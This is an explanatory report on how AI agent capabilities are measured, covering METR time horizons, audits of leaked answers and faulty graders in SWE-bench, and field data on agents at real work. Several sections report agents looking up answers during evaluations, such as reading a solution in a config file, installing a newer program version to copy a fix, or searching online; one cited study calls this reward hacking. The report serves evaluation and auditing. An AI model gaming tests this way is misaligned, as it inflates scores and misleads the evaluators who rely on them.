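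This effect can be large, as in METR's data. Between GPT-4 (version 1106) and GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold on the March 2025 suite and 59-fold on the January 2026 suite, though neither model had changed. METR could detect the shift because it reran 14 models on the new suite. If it had tested only newer models, it might have mistaken part of the shift for faster progress. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in the update, though much of the change since 2023 came from new estimates for old models.

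The effect is smaller over long periods, because a shift of one doubling matters much less in a trend of twelve doublings than in one of four. From 2019 onward, METR found a doubling time of 196 days with the old estimates and 197 with the new ones, although it had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models.

METR kept 102 of the old suite's 170 tasks unchanged, so an evaluator can compare models on those tasks alone to see whether the apparent acceleration remains. The new doubling time since 2023 falls within the old confidence interval, but that interval shows how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Because METR kept most of the old tasks, the shift is more notable than the interval suggests.

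The best time to test the same models on both the old and new suites is before the old one reaches its ceiling, while strong models still fail enough tasks to have precise scores on both. Waiting also risks losing access to older models. METR couldn't rerun some because companies had withdrawn them, and it tested two others on the new tasks before they became unavailable.

Overlap can't correct errors that affect only the longest tasks, a problem Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham for raising. If METR has overestimated the lengths of these tasks, its horizon estimates for the newest models are too long, but those for older models, which fail nearly all such tasks, are hardly affected. The chart would then show an acceleration that didn't happen, even if METR had run every model on every task.

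## Audits for leaked answers and faulty tasks

An agent's score can rise because answers have leaked or stop rising because the remaining tasks are faulty, and neither change reflects the agent's ability. Auditors therefore check what information the agent could have had beforehand and whether the grader would accept a correct solution.

### How answers reach an agent

In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, an agent must fix an old version of an open-source program. The developers' own fix is on the web, in later versions of the program. AI companies collect recent copies of popular software as training data, so they often collect the answers too. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing tests. More than 85% of the software projects used in them were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training, and more than half of the fixes were still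 in the projects' code.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports deliberately leaking six complete tests into a small model's training data, repeated three times and mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. The model averaged 53% on those tests, compared with 42% after training on ordinary examples alone.

A model can also learn from near copies of test questions, such as the same programming problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found near copies of 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test and of every problem in MBPP, another programming test. Companies usually filter out test questions by looking for matching text, but no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these near copies. *Silicon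 Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that discussions of a problem and fragments of its solution can point a model to the answer.

An agent with a browser or a command line can look up the answer during the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that this can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model. CAISI also found that agents had discovered the solution to one hacking exercise in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

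A company can tune its models to a known test without using any of the answers. It can write training tasks in the same style or keep whichever scaffold scores best.

### Which levels leaks distort

Easy questions probably leak most often. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that specialists write hard questions in more controlled settings and share them less widely, so scores on those questions stay more valid. Spiesberger and colleagues found near copies more often for the easier CodeForces problems. But an agent gains nothing from the answer to a task it would have solved anyway, so a leak at an easy level may barely change the score.

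Wu and colleagues recalculated leaderboard scores without the tasks whose fixes had probably been in the training data. For the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by at least 20% of their original value on tasks that take people one to four hours, and mostly by less than 10% on shorter ones. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test, the average fall was about 20% at the easy level and 40% at the medium level. Scores at the hard level didn't change because none of the ten best agents had solved any of the 36 tasks, although more than a third of the fixes had probably leaked. When the best agents failed tasks with leaked fixes on SWE-bench Verified, the most common reason was that they couldn't find where the fix belonged.

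The evidence for the long tasks is limited because only 25 of 42 remained for most agents. The leading agent's score fell from 45% (19 of 42) to 36% (9 of 25). The ten agents attempted the same tasks, so if the removed tasks happened to be easier, all ten scores would fall even without memorization.

Answers found online can help at every level because the agent only has to copy them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran a web-research agent on six sets of medical questions. Three of them show the pattern:

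| Questions | Accuracy on all | Accuracy where the agent found the answer online |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 87% | 95% (507 questions) |
| MedXpertQA | 41% | 74% (23 questions) |
| Part of Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 100% (3 questions) |

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 points on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the difference between the score on all the questions and the score on those for which the search returned no suspicious website. But the agent found the answer to only three questions, so copied answers can explain at most 2 points, unless the researchers missed some cases.

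Suppose half of the answers at each level have leaked. An agent solves a share p of the tasks without leaked answers. When the answer to one of the remaining tasks has leaked, the agent can use it with probability u. The leak then raises the agent's score by 0.5 × u × (1 − p).

| Level | Solved honestly | Gain from memorized answers | Gain from answers found online (u = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 4.5 points (u = 90%) | 4.8 points |
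| Medium | 40% | 18 points (u = 60%) | 28.5 points |
| Hard | 5% | 2.4 points (u = 5%) | 45 points |

Memorized answers matter most at the middle difficulty levels here, and answers found online matter most at the top. Tuning probably also affects the middle levels most, because a model learns little from training tasks it always passes or always fails.

### How a leak can look like progress

If newer models are better at finding leaked answers, their scores will rise faster than their ability to solve the tasks. Jain tested this at the coding software company Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain ran models on SWE-bench Multilingual in the usual environment and again in a sealed one, which hid the projects' later history and blocked most of the internet.

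| Model | Usual environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| Gain | 14.83 points | 5.97 points |

About three-fifths of the apparent gain disappeared in the sealed environment. Some of the lost gain may have come from legitimate help, such as online documentation, which that environment also blocked. GPT models generally showed smaller differences between the two environments, so the leak also affected comparisons between companies.

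Memorization can also make progress look slower than it was. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of SWE-bench Verified, removing the probable leaks lowered scores by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for models from 2025. With these corrections, a hypothetical rise in published scores from 20% to 75% would become a larger rise, from 11.5% to 71%.

*CoreEval* (2025) found that larger models gained more from the same leak. In one experiment, a measure of how much the leak inflated performance was 12.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5 for a 14-billion-parameter model. This need not contradict Wu and colleagues, because recent models can solve many leaked tasks without remembering the answer. But the finding means that a larger model can appear to have improved more than it has, even if both models trained on the same leaked questions.

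### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same. The audit behind this decision, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found faulty tasks and leaked answers.

The auditors selected 138 of the 500 tasks, or 27.6%, that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

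- In 35.5%, the grader's tests insisted on details of the solution that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the task never asked for.
- The other 5.1% had a variety of faults.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. An agent that writes a working solution under any other name fails.

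The audit implies a rough maximum score for an honest solver, meaning one that has never seen the answers:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 faulty tasks

82 / 500 ≈ 16% of the test

An honest solver might therefore score no higher than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, so scores had almost reached the test's practical ceiling.

This calculation assumes that all 362 tasks outside the sample are sound. They are at least solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but it may have memorized some of the answers. If honest solvers would fail some of those tasks, the true maximum is lower. The calculation also assumes that honest solvers fail every faulty task, but a lucky guess at a function's name might be enough to pass one. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole test, because the auditors deliberately chose tasks that o3 had trouble with.

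The best model's score of 80.9% may include some faulty tasks, so it may not have solved nearly all the sound ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the best model had passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones.

GPT-5.2's reasoning on one of the 31 tasks suggests how it passed. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model recalled that Django, the software the task involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests therefore increase the advantage a leak gives, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply details that other solvers would have to guess.

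To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the solution and tried different ways of getting the other model to reveal it. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much. All three models remembered some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change to the code from a short piece of the task description.
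- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for another task and quoted a comment in the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of the description and the fix from nothing but the task's identification number.

OpenAI's examples prove that leaks occurred, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks affected. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each task description to models piece by piece and had human experts judge whether the models supplied information that hadn't yet been revealed. Each model showed signs of a leak on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled the actual fix or the tests on more than 18%. The higher figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from general knowledge of the software.

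### What audits of SWE-bench Pro found

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's probes had found fewer and less serious leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

The next day, a forum post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, based partly on Claude's analysis. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the task's requirements. Another task's tests required a wrong answer, in which a function called "is not one of" returns false for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3.

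In May 2026, the company Datacurve compared SWE-bench Pro with its own test, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each test and had a language model judge the agents' solutions. SWE-bench Pro's graders had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve has an interest in this result, and the judging model can also make mistakes.

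OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them faulty, or 27.4% of the test. Software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 faulty, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

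The best score on the test was already 80.3%, even though 30% of its tasks are faulty. One reason is that some faults make tasks easier. The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Without these, faulty tasks make up about 25% of the test, so the maximum for an honest solver is near 75%, or about 77% by the agents' count.

The best score is higher than either estimate. Some models may have guessed the unstated requirements, but others looked up the answers. In Jain's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in the usual environment and 73.0%, just below the estimated maximum, in the sealed one.

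### Detecting leaks

Asking a model to recall an answer can give strong evidence of a leak, especially if the model quotes a comment it could hardly have guessed. Similar code is much weaker evidence, because the model may have taken it from the task description. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 251 solutions by an agent on SWE-bench, which found that the description contained the complete solution in about a third of cases. A model may also remember the idea behind a fix but write it differently, so a failure to recite the fix doesn't rule out a leak.

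Wu and colleagues therefore look for indirect evidence. They first check whether a model can complete rare pieces of code from the same project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. Then they check whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. On three models with known training data, the checks separated leaked tasks from clean ones well. But all the closed models they examined appeared to have been trained on every project, so their results depended almost entirely on the second check. That check shows that a fix was probably in the training data, but not that the model memorized or used it.

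Auditors can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an early example in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after that date. Usually the comparison is less clear, because the newer tasks may be harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 47% of SWE-bench Verified and only 17% of a set of tasks newer than the model, but leaks may not explain the whole gap. Companies don't always publish cutoff dates. Where a date was missing, Wu and colleagues assumed a cutoff three months before release.

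To avoid comparing different tasks, Chen and colleagues altered the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but kept the same bugs. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded description | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
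| New names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| New order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

An auditor who had only reworded the descriptions would have found almost nothing. Changing the names had the largest effect, but it makes knowledge that is useful in real work harder to apply, as well as remembered answers. A programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if every familiar name had changed.

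To check that the changes didn't simply make the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of these (17.3%) both before and after the changes. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily mask.

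A statistical model can also flag tasks that agents find easier than expected. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies this method to the Django task whose fix GPT-5.2 had reproduced for OpenAI. Agents passed it 72% of the time, and it was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Differences of that size are common, so the method can suggest which tasks to check for leaks but can't establish that a task leaked. Unexpectedly hard tasks are also worth checking because they may be faulty.

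Comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks shows whether it has memorized the public answers, provided both sets are equally difficult. But this comparison can miss training on near copies. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, so comparing the halves would not have detected the training.

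They recommend also reporting the score on a different test of the same ability. Training on MuSR didn't improve performance on such a test, but the model scored close to chance on it, so a small improvement might not have shown. After training on rewritten MBPP problems, the model's score on a second programming test rose from 55% to 67%. The training may have taught a more general skill, or the two tests may be too similar for one to serve as a check on the other.

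Records of runs can reveal answers that an agent looked up, but not answers that it remembered. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman found successful lookups in 0.1% of CAISI's records for SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% for Cybench, a hacking test. Jain found them in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro. The environments differed, but a low rate in one generation of models doesn't reliably predict a low rate in the next.

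A lookup also doesn't always raise the score. Shao and colleagues require an auditor to show that the test exposed an answer, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. In Jain's data, the agent looked up the answer in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

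### Defenses against leaks

Test designers often put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that companies can exclude them from training data. This works only if companies filter for the marker and nobody copies the tasks without it. Neither a marker nor a password on the test's files can protect a test like SWE-bench Verified, because the answers are in ordinary software files that don't have these protections.

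Blocking particular websites stops models from looking up answers in the most obvious places. NIST reports that models scored about 15% lower when the company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many tests. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it blocks GitHub and hides each project's history when it runs the test, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to cheat. Wang and colleagues found answers on exam-preparation sites and forums, which a short list of blocked sites would miss.

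Jain instead blocks everything except the sites from which programs download the software they need. Even these sites can contain answers. CAISI found o3 installing the latest version of a program to read how its developers had fixed the bug, so the evaluator also has to limit downloads to versions from before the fix. For tests of web research, where agents need to search, Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of sources.

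New tasks avoid old training data but must be replaced constantly. Chen and colleagues used a set of only 110 newer tasks, so a success rate of 50% would have a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. A program can generate new versions of tasks with much less effort, and Chen and colleagues' method can rename the same project differently for every run. But Shao and colleagues warn that an agent may work out the structure of the generator, and training on other versions of a task can also raise scores.

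Designers can also create new tasks. DeepSWE's 113 tasks require changes to real software, but according to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. The agents have no internet access. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve video games and searched the web for their names, rules and task descriptions to check that none had appeared before. They then showed screenshots to a model and asked it to name each game and describe how it works.

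| Test | Games recognized | Rules described |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 67% | 100% |
| LMGame-Bench | 100% | 100% |
| ORAK | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 0% | 50% |

The model described the rules of half the new games without recognizing any of them. This doesn't necessarily mean the games leaked, because anyone who has played a platform game can guess the rules of another from a picture. The check shows that the games are new, but not that the skills they require are new to the agents. It also applies only to models trained before the games became public.

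Private tasks stay useful for longer, but outsiders can't inspect them for faults. The forum user could examine SWE-bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because 731 of its tasks were public. If those tasks had been private, outsiders would have seen only the scores, and a grader that rejected correct solutions would have looked like a weakness of the models. Designers can reduce this risk by letting independent auditors inspect the tasks in confidence and by publishing old tasks after replacing them.

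## Observations of agents at real work

A test with sound tasks and no leaked answers may still poorly predict how well agents do the tasks people give them at work. Companies have begun to publish figures on such tasks, and a few experiments have studied agents, or people working with agents, under more realistic conditions.

### OpenAI's delegated research tasks

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which appeared on November 18. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed the tasks its researchers gave them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

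| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work affected success more than its length did. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The odds of success were 11 times as high for monitoring. The odds differed by a factor of only 1.6 between the two time bands in October. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, which would explain part of their advantage.

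OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), explains how the company measured success at the time. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The human times are also estimates. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

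OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise in the success rate since March doesn't measure a change in capability alone. In an invented example, if researchers at first delegated only serving code and later made monitoring 40% of the total, the success rate would rise from 25% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the activities for which agent use grew notably between January and August. But researchers also delegated more high-level and long tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate, so the rise could as easily understate the agents' improvement as overstate it.

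Unaided success is also a strict measure of usefulness. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some help would have succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks, twice the unaided rate. This may be why researchers value the agents highly. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them.

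### Naam's comparison with test horizons

Two days after OpenAI's November report, Kinniment and colleagues published time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. Yet OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person about a tenth of that time.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from such differences in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that test trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compares horizons at 80% success, with company figures from OpenAI and Google. For the test figures, he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons rather than using METR's own measurements.

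In Naam's comparison of matched models, the test horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model of September 1 has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

The 26.7 hours looks too high for an 80% horizon. It is about as long as METR's longest horizon in November, but that was for 50% success, and METR's 80% horizons were originally four to six times shorter than its 50% ones. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon would be between 4.5 and 7 hours, or roughly 23 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This makes Naam's matched ratio of 33 much more plausible than 133.

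OpenAI's two time bands also allow a rough estimate of a 50% horizon. A logistic curve through the two success rates for October, with each band placed at its geometric mean (2.8 and 5.7 hours), crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours.

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, November 2026 | 27 hours | 4.5 to 7 hours (from the usual ratio) |
| Delegated tasks at OpenAI | about 2.2 hours (from the two bands) | about 12 minutes (from Naam's ratios) |

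The gap is about twelvefold at 50% success and more than twentyfold at 80%. Naam is right that a test horizon doesn't show how long a job a researcher can delegate without supervision.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the test trends, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less from June to October than those trends predict. The two bands suggest more mixed progress. The same calculation puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March, so it doubled roughly every five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. Each month's figures rest on only two data points, and the 80% figures extrapolate far below the shorter band. Still, agents may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

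### Different clocks and missing context

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI are counting different people's hours. METR times people who are new to the task, and on its own software such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the project, 2.2 hours would correspond to between 11 and 40 hours for a newcomer. METR's 27 hours falls within that range, so this difference could account for the whole gap at 50% success. But OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, which could mean either kind of person.

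METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. For example, a researcher who asks an agent to "check whether the new data helps" may have a particular comparison in mind. If the agent can't find out which one, it may do competent work on the wrong question, even when the task is short.

Failures of this kind lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose an agent has horizons of 27 hours at 50% and 5.4 hours at 80% on clearly specified tasks. Suppose also that 15% of its tasks at work, whatever their length, are impossible because necessary information is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must now succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 50% horizon falls by only a third, to 18 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to about 65 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible,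 it would have no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

People also choose which tasks to delegate. They may keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make agents look better than they are. But they may also delegate tasks with poor odds of success if the request takes only two minutes to type, and many such attempts would lower the success rate. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had delegated at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours. That figure doesn't measure whether Codex completed the tasks, and it relies on a model's time estimates and on a 0.1% sample of users who allowed training on their queries.

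An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. This makes it less likely that the gap comes only from which tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate. But a model that does nine-tenths of an assignment well and one that does nothing useful would both fail to meet such a standard.

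### Human review of code that passed its tests

Work can also pass automatic tests without satisfying the person who asked for it. METR first examined this by having its staff review one model's code on 18 tasks and comparing their judgments with the test results. The model performed substantially worse when the reviewers considered the whole solution. The tasks required large changes, and the original human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. The reviewers were not the software's maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

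METR (2026) improved on this design in March. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 AI-written solutions, covering 95 tasks and five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether to accept each solution or request changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which their projects had once accepted, and this time accepted only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from differences in taste or standards, so METR adjusted for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

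After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in the 68% itself, which comes from 47 solutions and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Within that range, a raw rate of 34% could be adjusted to anywhere from 42% to 62%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but there is a gap, because even the model's unadjusted test score can be compared with how often maintainers accepted human work.

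Some rejected solutions failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's solutions were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its rejected solutions fell short only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. The acceptance rate alone would not have shown this improvement.

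The comparison partly favored the agents, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a solution include its own tests. But it also put them at a disadvantage, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

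It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

Stricter judging could greatly shorten a horizon. If reviewers rejected half of all test-passing solutions at every task length, an agent could not reach 80% acceptance at any length. It is unclear how much stricter judging explains the low success rates at OpenAI, because OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer.

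### Trials of people who work with AI

OpenAI's success rates have no control group of comparable researchers who did the same work without agents, so they can't be used to measure how much time the agents save. The saving also depends on how long people spend checking the results. For example, say a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If checking takes half an hour and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is about 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

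In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked with AI tools and, as a control, without them. Data from February to June of that year showed that the tools made the developers 20% slower. Many people had expected a speedup, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. The result is now out of date because it describes tools from early 2025.

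METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but this method had become hard to use. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and that some participants held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. For example, if AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and made no difference to the rest, but the developer submitted only the rest, the trial would find no benefit.

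METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Time had become harder to measure too, because some developers now ran several agents at once. If a developer supervises three tasks for an hour, it isn't obvious whether each took an hour or 20 minutes. METR concluded that the newer models sped developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggested, but it considered the data too unreliable for a firm estimate.

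In a pilot from November 2026, METR got around the refusals by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). Each person had eight hours of active working time, which excludes time spent waiting for an agent. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

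This design measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, not of AI over no AI. It also uses only one task, in optimization, where agents are strong. For a researcher who spends half the day on such work, doing that half 1.8 times as fast would make the whole day's work only about 1.3 times as fast. The pilot is still much better evidence of a causal effect than a rise in success rates on tasks that people chose themselves, because randomly assigned groups are unlikely to differ much except by chance.

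### Companies as their own observers

Most field data come from the companies that build the agents, and much of the data measures activity. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI notes that a shift to more expensive models may account for part of the increase. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as fast. That estimate is far below eightfold, so the amount of code merged is not a reliable measure of research progress.

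Companies can also judge themselves by goals they set. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An unaided success rate of 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks is compatible with that claim, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require a particular success rate. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the 35% figure, which does little to promote its products.

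Naam's comparison includes hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable detail. Outside evaluators can fill such gaps only as far as the company lets them. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's fall assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators with full access to a company's records can't be sure how much its agents have sped up the work.
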